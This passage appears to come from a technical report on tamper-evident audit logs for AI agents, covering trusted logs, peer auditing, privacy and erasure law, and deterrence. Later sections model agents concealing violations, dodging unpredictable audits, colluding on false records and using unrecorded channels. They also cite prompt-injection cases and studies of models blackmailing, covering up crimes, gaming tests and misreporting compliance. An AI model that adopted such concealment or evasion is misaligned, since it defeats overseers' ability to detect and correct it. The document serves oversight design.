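A machine that reuses a mandate or shows an old limit is giving a false picture of its own records. Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), in *Attested Append-Only Memory*, designed a small trusted component, called A2M, to prevent this even when the rest of the machine is dishonest. It keeps numbered logs and has three main operations:

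- *Append* writes a value to the next free position. No operation can replace a value once it is there.
- *Lookup* returns a signed statement of what a given position contains.
- *End* returns a signed statement of the latest entry. The statement includes a random number that the reader has just chosen, so the machine can't reuse an old one.

Suppose the companies agree that every mandate has its own A2M log, and that only the firm named at position 1 may pay under that mandate. The purchasing agent's machine enters the first payment firm at position 1. When the second firm asks about that position, it receives a signed statement naming the first firm, so it refuses to pay.

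The companies have to fix the log position in advance. Otherwise the machine could record one company's name at position 1 and the other's at position 2, and show each company only the entry that names it. Chun and colleagues point out that a log position can correspond to one step in a procedure, so the machine can give only one answer for that step.

If the company records every change of limit in such a log, the payment firm can use the *end* operation to get the latest entry just before it pays, and so avoid relying on an outdated limit. The random number also defeats the truncation attack, because the machine can't present a shortened log as current.

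A2M does not stop an agent from telling everyone the same lie. If the purchasing agent appends a false price of $4,800, everyone who asks will get that price.

#### Why fewer replicas are enough

The paper's best-known result is about services that run on several computers, called replicas, so that they keep working correctly when some are faulty. A faulty replica may crash or send false messages. Suppose the payment firm keeps account balances on N replicas, up to f of which may be faulty. If an account contains $6,000 and two requests for $5,800 each arrive, the replicas have to agree on which came first.

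They decide by voting, and a decision needs q votes. The honest replicas must be able to decide even if all the faulty ones stay silent, so q can be at most N − f. Any two groups of q replicas also have at least 2q − N members in common. In an ordinary system, this overlap must include an honest replica, which will not vote for two different orders. The overlap therefore needs at least f + 1 members:

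```
q ≤ N − f
2q − N ≥ f + 1
so N − 2f ≥ f + 1, which gives N ≥ 3f + 1
```

With A2M, each replica has to enter its vote in its trusted log, and the others accept the vote only with the signed statement for that position. A faulty replica can no longer vote both ways. The overlap can then be a single replica, even a faulty one:

```
2q − N ≥ 1
so N − 2f ≥ 1, which gives N ≥ 2f + 1
```

| Faulty replicas to tolerate | Replicas needed without A2M | Replicas needed with A2M |
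|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

Chun and colleagues show that an ordinary system of four replicas can fail if two are faulty. The faulty replicas can lead one correct replica to accept request A as the first and the other to accept request B. In their tests, a file server using the A2M method was about 4% slower than one using ordinary replication, and about 24% slower than a single server without replicas.

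The paper describes five ways to build the trusted component, from a separate service to a special chip. All five work if an intruder has taken over the main software, but only the separate service and the chip work if the machine's owner is dishonest. A payment firm that distrusts the company would need one of those two.

The method also assumes that honest replicas reach the same result when given the same requests in the same order. A language model doesn't reliably do this, unlike a program that adds up balances, so a company can replicate the ledger of mandates and payments more easily than the agent that decides what to buy.

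### Machines that audit each other

PeerReview needs no trusted component. Each machine keeps its own log and exchanges signed hashes with every message, as the company and the payment firm did. The system then assigns every machine a few others as auditors. The paper calls them witnesses, but they do more than the witnesses that countersign checkpoints, since they also read the entries. An audit works as follows:

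1. Anyone who receives a signed hash from a machine forwards it to that machine's auditors.
2. An auditor takes the oldest and newest of these hashes and demands every entry between them. All the other signed hashes must lie on that one chain.
3. The auditor replays the log from a recent snapshot, as Alice did with Bob's software.
4. If the chain or the outputs don't match, the auditor has evidence that any other machine can check, and the machine is *exposed*.
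5. A machine that fails to answer becomes *suspected*, and the others can refuse to deal with it until it responds.

Step 2 exposes an agent that keeps one log for the manager and another for the payment firm. The manager and the firm have both passed the agent's signed hashes to the same auditors, who will find that no single chain contains them all. If the agent instead keeps one honest log, that log will contain both the $4,800 message and the $5,800 message, and step 3 can reveal the contradiction.

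Under the paper's assumptions, honest machines eventually expose or permanently suspect at least one culprit behind every fault that affects them. This culprit may be an accomplice that passed on the fault's effects. They never expose an honest machine, though they may temporarily suspect a slow one.

Haeberlen and colleagues tried the system on a video network in which 100 viewers had to pass the stream on to one another. When one viewer refused to forward anything, the others exposed it and stopped sending it video. A viewer that forwarded only when challenged still received most of the stream but had to send more data than if it had cooperated.

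Auditing slows servers and adds network traffic. With two auditors per file server, each server handled about a third as many requests, because it was also rechecking the work of two others. Postponing the audits until quiet periods restored nearly all the lost speed during short bursts. In an email system with five auditors per machine, average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits a second.

The number of auditors each machine needs depends on how much certainty the operators want. If 100 of 1,000 machines are faulty, a machine needs 100 auditors to guarantee that it or at least one of them is honest. If the system picks auditors at random, five are usually enough. The chance that all five are faulty is about 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the chance of this happening to at least one of the 1,000 machines is about 1%.

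#### What language models do to the assumptions

PeerReview assumes that messages between honest machines eventually arrive, that nobody can break the hashes or forge the signatures, and that each machine has one lasting identity. The auditors also need a copy of the software that behaves identically when given the same inputs. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe agents built on language models as non-deterministic, so these agents may not meet this last requirement.

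An honest purchasing agent might choose one supplier during the original run and another during the replay. PeerReview would treat the difference as proof of a fault, breaking its guarantee that it will never expose an honest machine as faulty. Haeberlen and colleagues remove ordinary randomness by recording its source, such as the starting value of a random number generator, but a company that rents a model can't record the sources of variation inside the provider's servers. An auditor could replay the model's recorded replies, as Shah does, but this would leave the model itself unaudited.

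Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, the payment firm would have to give its auditors a working copy of its agent, including the instructions and stored data that determine its behaviour, and some auditors might work for competitors. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving sensitive parts out of the audit, but for an agent those could be the parts that matter most.

An alternative that suits agents better is to check the log against written rules. An auditor's software can confirm that each payment was within its mandate, was approved beforehand and went to the supplier named in the order. Any two auditors who apply these rules to the same entries will get the same answer, regardless of how the model reached its decisions.

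An audit can detect only behavior that the rules forbid. In the paper's example, a shared storage system lets users choose how much space to contribute. If zero is a valid choice, no audit can expose the users who contribute nothing. A purchasing agent that always picks a poor supplier at $49.99 would pass an audit for the same reason. Haeberlen and colleagues also warn that detection alone isn't enough when a fault does irreversible harm, such as a cash machine paying out money. The payment firm should therefore check the mandate before it pays and use the audit to find what that check missed.

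### What current proposals require

Recent proposals for agents require more shared infrastructure than PeerReview does. The ledger in *Distributional AGI Safety* is part of a controlled market, separate from the open internet. An agent needs a permanent cryptographic identity to enter this market, and Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory to link that identity to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The same applies to agents that other agents create.

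The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 recommends three things for companies that have agreed on common rules. These are a shared identity system, a shared log that every participant can check for tampering, and segments in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions. They add that a signature shows the company vouched for the entry, which is useful in a dispute because the company can't later disown it, but doesn't prove that the action happened. Companies cannot assume that they share common rules on the open internet, where agents meet strangers.

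The remaining proposals are mostly individual drafts hosted by the IETF. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an overall design in which users, agents and services each record their own behaviour and pass a common identifier along with every request. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines the fields of a log entry. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) and *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) adapt SCITT, an existing standard for supply-chain records, to AI agents.

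| Proposal | What it requires | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | A hashed ledger, and a directory of agents and their owners | At the edge of the controlled market |
| Reid and colleagues | Shared identities, a shared log and signed segments | Where companies have no common rules |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Records from every party, linked by a common identifier | Independent logging is optional, and blocking actions in real time is out of scope |
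| Sahu | Signed, chained receipts, with one log for each signer | Whoever checks the logs has to join them |
| Sharif | Chained entries with fixed fields | Signatures are optional, and the delegation entry has no field for the receiving agent's signature |

Because of the gap in Sharif's format, the company's log entry in the $5,800 dispute would show that its agent delegated the payment, but would not by itself show that the payment firm received the request.

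None of these drafts is a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless its author updates it. Emirdag's April version reached its expiry date in October, Nelson's June version will do so on 15 December, and Sharif posted a new version in August. Sahu compares the receipt format with seven similar ones. Two companies that choose different formats can still cite each other's entries by hash, but their auditors will need software for both. A company that signs a contract now should name the exact version of the format.

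### Agents that sign the same false story

Suppose the purchasing agent and the payment agent both record $4,800 while the bank sends $5,800. Their entries cite each other correctly, and the second signature makes the false figure look better supported than it would in a single agent's log.

PeerReview isn't guaranteed to catch this. It detects a fault only if an honest machine receives a message that the fault has affected, and an accomplice can withhold the evidence. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that a fault no honest machine can observe matters little in practice. This is reasonable for a video network but not for money, because the company can lose $1,000 even though every message its honest machines received looked correct. It has to check the sum with the bank, which had no part in the agents' agreement.

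The 1% figure above applies to auditors that fail independently, but agents that run the same model and read the same text may fail together. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts. An instruction hidden in a log entry could similarly mislead every agent that audits the log. At least one auditor should be plain software that checks fixed rules, because such software doesn't follow instructions in the text it reads.

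#### Shedding a bad history

A record of past misconduct is useful only if it stays attached to whoever was responsible. An agent that can create a new key for free can cheat, abandon the key and return with a clean history. Reid and colleagues describe a slower version of this scheme, in which an agent builds trust over many small deals and then cheats on a large one.

An operator can also corrupt the audit by registering new identities. If one operator registers so many machines that half of the network is dishonest, five randomly chosen auditors will all be dishonest about one time in 32. In a network of 1,000 machines, about 31 would have no honest auditor.

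Tomašev and colleagues propose tying each agent to a legal owner and making it deposit a bond before it takes on high-stakes work. If cheating brings in $800 and the chance of losing the bond is 50%, the bond has to exceed $1,600 to make cheating unprofitable, since a $1,000 bond would cost the cheat only $500 on average. A legal owner is harder to replace than a key, but it could be a company registered last week, so a new owner's agents should start with small sums.

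#### Messages outside the record

Agents can also coordinate over channels that aren't recorded. The security company Zenity Labs showed that a planted instruction could make an agent set up a new chat connection. According to Reid and colleagues, the agent then accepted and answered messages from the attacker's Telegram bot. They propose letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list and having it read any address another agent supplies as text, without following it as a link.

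An approved list doesn't stop agents from hiding signals in permitted messages, for example in the exact amount or timing of a bid. Agents may not even need messages to keep prices high, since each can watch the others' prices, learn that every cut is matched and stop cutting. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in local markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, which had no explicit means of communicating. Those algorithms were not language models, but even complete logs of their activity would have contained no conspiracy.

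### When a shared record helps a cartel

Shared records could also make collusion easier. When sellers agree to keep prices high, each can gain by secretly offering a discount. A trustworthy record of every sale would let the others detect the discount and retaliate.

Something like this happened in Denmark after the competition authority began in 1993 to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. The authority hoped to strengthen competition, but within a year average prices for the published grades had risen by about 15 to 20%. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), the economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that stronger demand and limited capacity explained little of the rise. They concluded that publication had probably softened competition by exposing discounts that had been confidential. A rise of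 that size would raise the price of the purchasing agent's $50 part to between $57.50 and $60.

This case covers one product in one small country, and concrete is unusually prone to the problem because it is expensive to transport and each region has few sellers. But agents would respond to a published price far faster than the Danish firms did, and they would know from the signed entries that the price was genuine.

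The usual proposal is to let overseers, but not competitors, read the entries. The Danish authority could have collected the same prices without publishing them. Tomašev and colleagues want to restrict market-wide reports of incidents and vulnerabilities to vetted human overseers and designated monitoring systems, and to hide the details of the monitoring from the agents. Reid and colleagues would have companies share monitoring data with the operator of the common framework. The operator could then look for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved.

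Restricting access to the records answers the objection to publishing prices, and is a good reason not to copy PeerReview's rule that any machine may inspect any other. But sellers can still share records voluntarily. Each supplier keeps a signed record of every sale it makes, and the signature would prove to a rival, as well as to an arbitrator, that the record is genuine. Market rules should therefore forbid suppliers from showing these records to competitors. The overseer should also monitor prices, because a cartel can hide its messages more easily than the prices its customers pay.

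## Deciding what to keep, for how long, and who may see it

A company may want to keep its agents' logs from people other than competitors, because the entries can hold sensitive information. The purchasing agent's entries contain the manager's name, the supplier's prices and perhaps the card number from that old email. An agent that books medical appointments or sorts job applications handles far more sensitive material. If a password ends up in an ordinary log by accident, somebody can delete the line, but on write-once storage the line stays until the lock expires, and in a hash chain removing it looks like tampering.

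If a password ends up in a write-once record, the company can change the password. A diagnosis is harder to deal with because it stays true of the patient, who in Europe may have a legal right to have it erased. The usual solution is to make only a hash permanent and keep the content where the company can still destroy it.

### Sealing an entry without exposing it

The recorder should first drop whatever no reader will need. Filters that look for passwords help but miss some, so it is better if the agent never sees a real one. A side benefit of Airlock's fake credentials is that a log that captures one leaks nothing useful.

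For entry 7, the recorder then does the following:

1. It generates a random number, called a salt, and a random encryption key, both used for this entry only.
2. It hashes the salt and the content together.
3. It encrypts the salt and the content with the key and puts the result in ordinary storage.
4. It writes a short record to the log, with the entry's number, time, type and salted hash. The Merkle tree, the witnesses and any blockchain anchor cover only these records.
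5. It sends the key to a separate key store and erases its own copy.

```
c7   = H(s7 ‖ content7)
box7 = Encrypt(k7, s7 ‖ content7)
E7   = number, time, type, c7
```

A reader who receives k7 opens the box, recomputes c7 and checks the inclusion proof as before. The company erases the entry by destroying k7 and deleting the box. The salted hash c7 stays in the log, so every other entry still verifies. Entry 7 is then evidence only that the agent made a payment at a certain time.

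Encryption is useful even if the company can delete the content, because copies of the box end up in backups, some of which may be on write-once storage. Destroying one 32-byte key makes every copy unreadable.

### Why the hash needs a salt

Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone can guess the content, hash the guess and check whether the two hashes match. Suppose the supplier knows everything in an entry except one field. The table shows how long it would take to try every possible value of that field at 10 million hashes a second, a plausible speed for a good laptop.

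| Unknown field | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused | 2 | Instant |
| Date of birth within 100 years | 36,525 | 0.004 seconds |
| Sum up to $10,000, in cents | 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| Nine-digit identity number | 1 billion | 100 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10 billion | 17 minutes |
| Any of these with an unknown 128-bit salt | At least 3.4 × 10³⁸ | At least 10²⁴ years |

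Readers routinely receive such hashes. The inclusion proof for entry 7 contains h8, the hash of entry 8, so an auditor allowed to see only the payment could test guesses about the delivery. Each entry therefore needs its own salt. If the salt were shared, a reader who opened one entry could test guesses about every other entry in the log. An anchor can also allow such guessing if an epoch closes on a timer and contains only one entry, because the root on the blockchain then depends only on that entry and on values that are already public.

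*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash of the plain content without mentioning a salt, so anyone holding its event records could test guesses about short or predictable entries. A company that adopts the design should add a salt.

### Three keys out of a thousand

If each log entry is encrypted with its own key, a company can open part of its log to an auditor and keep the rest closed. In the example from *Agent Flight Recorder*, an auditor investigates three events out of a thousand. The auditor can first read the event records, which show the tool and time of each action in clear text, and then ask the company for the keys to the three relevant entries. It is important that the auditor chooses the entries, because the company could leave out embarrassing ones.

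The paper derives its keys from one master secret, using a standard function called HKDF:

```
epoch key:  K(t)   = HKDF(master secret, epoch t)
event key:  k(t,i) = HKDF(K(t), event i)
```

An event key reveals nothing about other events, but an epoch key opens every event in its epoch. If three relevant events are in different epochs of 100 events each, and a court orders the company to hand over the epoch keys, the other side can read all 300 events. The paper acknowledges this limit and claims selective disclosure only when the company cooperates with the audit.

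Derived keys also make erasure harder. If the company deletes k(t,i), anyone with the epoch key can compute it again, so the paper says the company must destroy or replace the epoch key material. By the same logic, that is not enough while the master secret survives, because anyone who has it can regenerate the epoch key.

Using a separate random key for each entry avoids the problem. The company has to store all the keys, but 100,000 of them take up only 3.2 MB. It also needs an index of which entries concern which person, so that it can find the right keys when someone asks for erasure. If an entry names both the manager and a salesperson, separate keys for their details let the company erase one person's details and keep the other's. Separate salted hashes for each field would let an auditor check the $5,800 without learning who approved it.

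Destroying a key does not erase text that an auditor has already decrypted and saved. The audit contract should specify when the auditor must delete those copies.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016) obliges an organisation to erase personal data without undue delay in several situations, such as when it no longer needs the data for their original purpose or obtained them unlawfully. The duty does not apply to the extent that the organisation needs the data to comply with another legal obligation or to pursue or defend a legal claim. So the manager could not make the company erase the approval of the $5,800 order in the middle of a dispute about it. After the dispute, the company would need another reason to keep the manager's name.

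The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has applied these rules to blockchains. It published draft guidelines in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* found very few changes between the two. The final version, *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), rejects technical impossibility as an excuse. If a chain's designers provided no way to delete data, complying may mean deleting the whole chain.

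Several points in the guidelines bear directly on the design above:

- Encrypted data and salted hashes are still personal data while the key or salt exists. Unsalted, unkeyed hashes generally give too little protection on a public chain.
- Destroying a key protects people only until somebody breaks the encryption, and it does not help if the key has already leaked. The company should delete the encrypted content too where it can, and never put it on a public chain.
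- The lifetime of the chain is not automatically an acceptable retention period.
- Retention limits cover identifiers as well as content. If the manager signs approvals with a personal key, the public key in the log can identify the manager for years, so the signature belongs inside the encrypted box.

The EDPB's guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. In one passage the EDPB advises against putting personal data on a chain, whether in clear text, encrypted or hashed. In another it accepts a keyed hash as proof that a document exists, provided the document is stored elsewhere. The cautious course is to put only the root of a tree of salted hashes on the chain. Chains that a single organisation runs for itself are partly outside the guidelines' scope, which may exclude many companies' internal logs, although the GDPR still applies to them.

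#### The AI Act's logging rules

The GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data, while the AI Act sets a minimum time for keeping logs. That minimum applies to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. It would probably cover an agent that sorts job applications but not one that buys machine parts.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires automatic logging that helps people identify risks and monitor how a system operates. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the log must include the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, so these logs must contain personal data.

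The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets the same minimum for companies that provide the systems. Both articles make an exception where other law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule.

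The GDPR and the AI Act each make an exception for the other. The GDPR suspends erasure where another law requires the data, and the AI Act suspends its six-month minimum where data protection law requires something else. A sensible reading is that the company keeps the entry for six months but removes personal details that the logging duty doesn't require, though a regulator or court may disagree.

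Article 12 does not require the log to be tamper-evident, as *Agent Flight Recorder* also notes. An ordinary text file could satisfy the article's wording, although the Act has separate cybersecurity requirements for the system as a whole. Article 12 leaves each company to decide whether to use hash chains and witnesses.

The logging duties will also take effect later than many compliance guides say. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

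| Systems | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as products or safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that regularly replaces the model behind its agent should not count on this exemption.

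### Correcting an entry without hiding the correction

An error in a write-once record can be corrected by adding a later entry, just as accountants reverse a wrong figure instead of erasing it. The EDPB accepts that such an entry can satisfy the right to correction in some cases, even though the first entry remains visible.

Adding a correcting entry works well for a wrong price, but less well if entry 5 names the wrong employee as having approved the overspending, because the employee's name would stay permanently beside the accusation. The company should add the correcting entry and, once it no longer needs the original content for a claim, destroy the key to that content.

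A **redactable chain** goes further and lets named parties replace an entry without breaking any hash. It uses a special hash function with a secret number x. The designers publish two values, g and h = g^x, and compute the hash of content m with a random number r like this:

```
CH(m, r) = g^m · h^r = g^(m + x·r)
```

Anyone can compute this from g and h. Whoever knows x can also find a second pair of numbers with the same hash, because only the sum m + x·r has to stay the same. Take x = 7 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let m be the price per unit, so that the original entry has m = 58, with r = 20:

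```
original:     58 + 7 × 20 = 198, remainder 97
replacement:  48 + 7 × 7  = 97,  remainder 97
```

The holder of x can replace $58 with $48 without invalidating any later hash, root or countersignature. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or specially chosen curves, so outsiders cannot work out x.

If nobody knows x, the same formula is a type of commitment that the EDPB recommends considering. Every possible price matches the hash for some value of r, so the hash alone reveals nothing about the price, however powerful the reader's computer. A future quantum computer could recover x, which would let someone match the same hash to a different price. The hash would then lose its value as evidence, though the original price would stay private.

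| Method | What a later reader sees | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting entry | Both versions | Erasure |
| Key destruction | A record whose content nobody can read | The content as evidence |
| Redactable chain | Only the new version | The ability of a saved checkpoint to expose a change |

The last loss undermines the central purpose of a write-once record. A reader who kept the old root could no longer tell that entry 7 had changed, and would have to trust the people who hold x. Splitting x among several parties and making them log each replacement reduces the danger, but if they agree not to log one, readers cannot detect it from the hashes. A correcting entry combined with key destruction meets nearly all the same needs and leaves a visible gap, so it is the better choice for agents.

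Rewriting an ordinary blockchain may not erase the data either, because, as the EDPB notes, some copies of the original block might survive.

### How much one agent's history takes up

The table is based on an agent that performs 10,000 actions a day. It uses the figure of 512 bytes per event from *Agent Flight Recorder* for the log records, plus an assumed 10 KB per event for the text of web pages and documents the agent reads, or 1 MB if the agent saves screenshots. It includes a five-year column because, as the EDPB mentions, EU rules on crypto-assets and money laundering can require firms to keep transaction data for at least that long after a business relationship ends.

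| What the company stores | Per day | Six months | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log records, 512 bytes each | 5.1 MB | 0.94 GB | 9.3 GB |
| Keys, 32 bytes each | 0.32 MB | 0.06 GB | 0.58 GB |
| Encrypted text, 10 KB per event | 100 MB | 18 GB | 183 GB |
| Encrypted screenshots, 1 MB per event | 10 GB | 1.8 TB | 18 TB |

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, five years of text costs less than $4 a month to store, and five years of screenshots costs about $365 a month. Storing repeated material only once can reduce these costs. For example, most of LogAct's log was fixed instructions, which a recorder could save once and refer to by hash.

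Cost will therefore rarely force a company to delete text, and some companies will be tempted to keep everything. Old text can still leak, though, and lawyers can demand it. The company should set a period for each kind of content before the agent starts work, and sort the keys by expiry date so that software can destroy them on schedule. For the purchasing agent, this would be a reasonable start:

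| Content | Keep for | Who may decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and card numbers | Not at all | Nobody |
| Web pages and the agent's reasoning | Six months | Monitors, and investigators after an incident |
| Prices, approvals and payments | As long as tax law or a possible claim requires | Auditors, and the supplier for its own orders |
| Salted hashes, times and entry types | As long as anyone relies on the log, if they identify nobody | No decryption needed |

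### Who should hold the keys

Key destruction gives a dishonest company a new way to hide the $5,800. It can leave entry 7 in place, destroy k7 and claim that somebody asked for erasure. The inclusion proof still passes, and so do the witnesses' checks. An agent with access to the key store could do the same.

The agent should therefore have no access to the decryption keys, and neither should the team that runs it. The recorder can encrypt each entry's key with the key store's public key, so that an intruder who later takes over the recorder cannot open old entries. The key store itself should not answer to one person. Secret sharing splits a key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it, while fewer than k reveal nothing. The key is gone once fewer than k shares remain:

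```
shares needed to read:               k
shares that must go to destroy it:   n − k + 1
```

| Rule | Holders needed to read | Holders needed to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The company's privacy officer, its internal auditors and an outside accounting firm could each hold one share of an entry's key, with any two shares enough to rebuild it. None of them could read or destroy the entry alone. For a lawful erasure, all three should delete their shares, since two holders who secretly kept theirs could still rebuild the key. Losing two shares by accident, such as in a fire, would also make the entry permanently unreadable.

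The holders should also record every destruction in the log, with the entry's number, the legal ground and the names of the offices that agreed, but not the erased details. The EDPB says deletion needs governance and traceability. Before agreeing to destroy a key, the holders should check for open disputes and official orders. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order companies whose systems it supervises to keep the data it needs to check compliance, and scheduled key destruction has to stop when such an order arrives.

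For payments, the strongest protection is a second copy that the company cannot destroy. The recorder can encrypt the order and payment entries separately for the supplier, which then keeps its own key and copy. Anyone who wants those data erased will have to ask both firms. The purchase contract can also set a date before which neither side may destroy its keys, and provide that a party who does so anyway loses any dispute over the entry's contents.

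## Reading the record and acting on it

The company and the supplier could each keep a perfect copy of entry 7 for ten years without anybody opening it. The unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address were in public logs for more than 18 months before Cloudflare noticed them.

A permanent record can restrain an agent in two ways. Overseers may read it, find the $5,800 payment and act, perhaps by recovering the $800 over the limit or cutting off the agent's access to the payment service. The agent may also stay within the limit because it expects somebody to read the record. Catching an agent works whatever it wants or believes, but deterrence works only if the agent responds to the prospect of getting caught, either because it weighs the risk during a run or because its training penalised similar conduct.

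Economists describe deterrence with a simple comparison. Let G be the agent's gain from misconduct, p the probability that somebody audits the run, s the probability that the evidence survives until then, and F the penalty. Misconduct pays when

```
G > p × s × F
```

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 10 and audits of 20% of runs, the right-hand side is 2s, so misconduct is unprofitable only if the evidence survives more than half the time. The table gives the survival rate needed for other values, again with a gain of 1.

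| Runs audited | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No rate is high enough | Over 40% |
| 20% | Over 50% | Over 10% |
| 50% | Over 20% | Over 4% |

Write-once storage raises s for entries that have reached the log, but it does not raise p. If nobody reads the log, p is zero and even perfect evidence has no deterrent effect. Auditors also overlook some violations. If they miss a fifth of those in the runs they audit, the 50% in the table rises to 62.5%.

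### When the agent can hide what it did

The comparison treats the survival of evidence as fixed, but an agent may be able to reduce it. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) model this possibility in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, using a provider and an agent. The provider writes the agent's objective, including the size of the penalties, and commits to a lottery that decides how each run is checked. The agent knows the odds and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into concealing it, for example by rewriting its command history or routing a step through a part of the system with less logging.

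In an invented example, the penalty is 10, and an agent that conceals a violation reduces its payoff by 1.2 but cuts the chance that the evidence survives from 100% to 20%. Its expected loss is then 10p if it breaks the rules openly and 1.2 + 2p if it conceals the violation. One agent would gain 1.3 from a violation and another would gain 3.

| Runs audited | Cost if open | Cost if concealed | Agent that gains 1.3 | Agent that gains 3 | Chance of catching the agent that gains 3 |
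|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.4 | Violates openly | Violates openly | 10% |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | Obeys | Violates and conceals | 4% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.2 | Obeys | Violates and conceals | 10% |

Raising audits from 10% to 20% of runs deters one agent but leads the other to conceal its violations, so auditors are less likely to catch it than before. Gans and Holden's main warning is that more frequent audits can deter some violations while making the rest better concealed. A company that counted only the violations it caught might think it had nearly solved the problem.

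The obvious answer is a larger penalty. Penalties for people are limited because offenders have only so much money and workers can refuse jobs that carry ruinous fines, but a provider that writes an agent's objective does not face these limits. The agent that gains 3 nets 1.8 after concealment. Dividing that by the 20% chance that the evidence survives gives 9, so deterring the agent requires auditing more than 9/F of all runs, where F is the penalty. That is 90% of runs with a penalty of 10 and 0.9% with a penalty of 1,000.

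The calculation no longer holds if the same 1.2 of effort erases all the evidence. The agent then gains a net 1.8 from concealed misconduct, however often the provider audits and however large the penalty. Gans and Holden prove more generally that no combination of audits and penalties deters all agents if erasing the evidence takes less effort than the violation is worth to them.

In the model, write-once records remove one easy way to erase evidence, which allows rare audits with large penalties to work. They don't stop an agent from bypassing the recorder or giving it a false account.

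The audits must also be unpredictable. Suppose the agent that gains 3 can find out, by giving up 0.3, whether a run will be audited, and breaks the rules only when it won't be. On average it gains 3(1 − p) − 0.3, which is positive unless the company audits at least 90% of runs, whatever the penalty. Because a durable log preserves the evidence, the company can wait until a run has finished to decide at random whether to audit it, when the agent can no longer act on the result.

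Gans and Holden also suggest giving credit to an agent that stops and reports that it cannot do a task. Without that credit, an agent with an impossible task loses nothing by cheating if the only penalty is losing the task's reward.

Gans and Holden's paper is theoretical. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that it contains no measured failure rates and tests none of its proposals in a working company. The large penalties are its least certain part. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal penalty may not change how an agent ranks its options, and that concealment may cost an agent nothing if it uses the provider's computers.

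### Do language models respond to being watched?

Some models behave well in tests, but it is hard to establish why. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on simulated blackmail, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it seemed to be a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that most of 16 models helped a company suppress evidence of a crime, often stating in their reasoning that they were covering it up. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI refused, but the paper cautions that they may have recognised the scenario as a test or met similar ones in training.

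Such results can be read in two ways. The hopeful reading is that logging deters misconduct, because the model behaves well when it expects somebody to look. The other is that the model behaves well only when it appears to be supervised, so its conduct there is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. In either case, an agent that knows its log is read would produce the same clean log. To measure how much the good conduct depends on observation, the company could give the purchasing agent the same job many times, include a notice in half the runs that auditors read every entry, and secretly record all the runs. If the agent exceeds its limit more often without the notice, every action the recorder doesn't cover is a risk.

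*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) came close to this design in an experiment on coding agents, which could pass a set of tests either by following the specification or by cheating. A warning that somebody would review the work deterred only one of the models registered for the study, while one sentence stating the rule ended the cheating in all of them. For these agents, an unclear rule seems to have been a bigger problem than a low risk of getting caught. The agents' own reports were of limited use, since 22% described rule-breaking code as compliant.

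Observation without the power to intervene may also do little. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had language models set prices in a simulated two-seller market and compared passive logging, a single request to revise the price, and a veto. The veto lowered Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level, and the revision request lowered DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three.

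*Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* reports that agents that knew about the monitor were substantially harder to catch, and that telling the monitor more about the agent helped less than expected. Training can also make misconduct harder to detect, even if no agent weighs its chances of being caught. If a developer penalises only the misconduct it detects, the behaviour that remains after training may be whatever the detector missed. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models this process. A company that retrains its agent on violations found in the log should therefore keep at least one detector out of the training process and use it to check the result.

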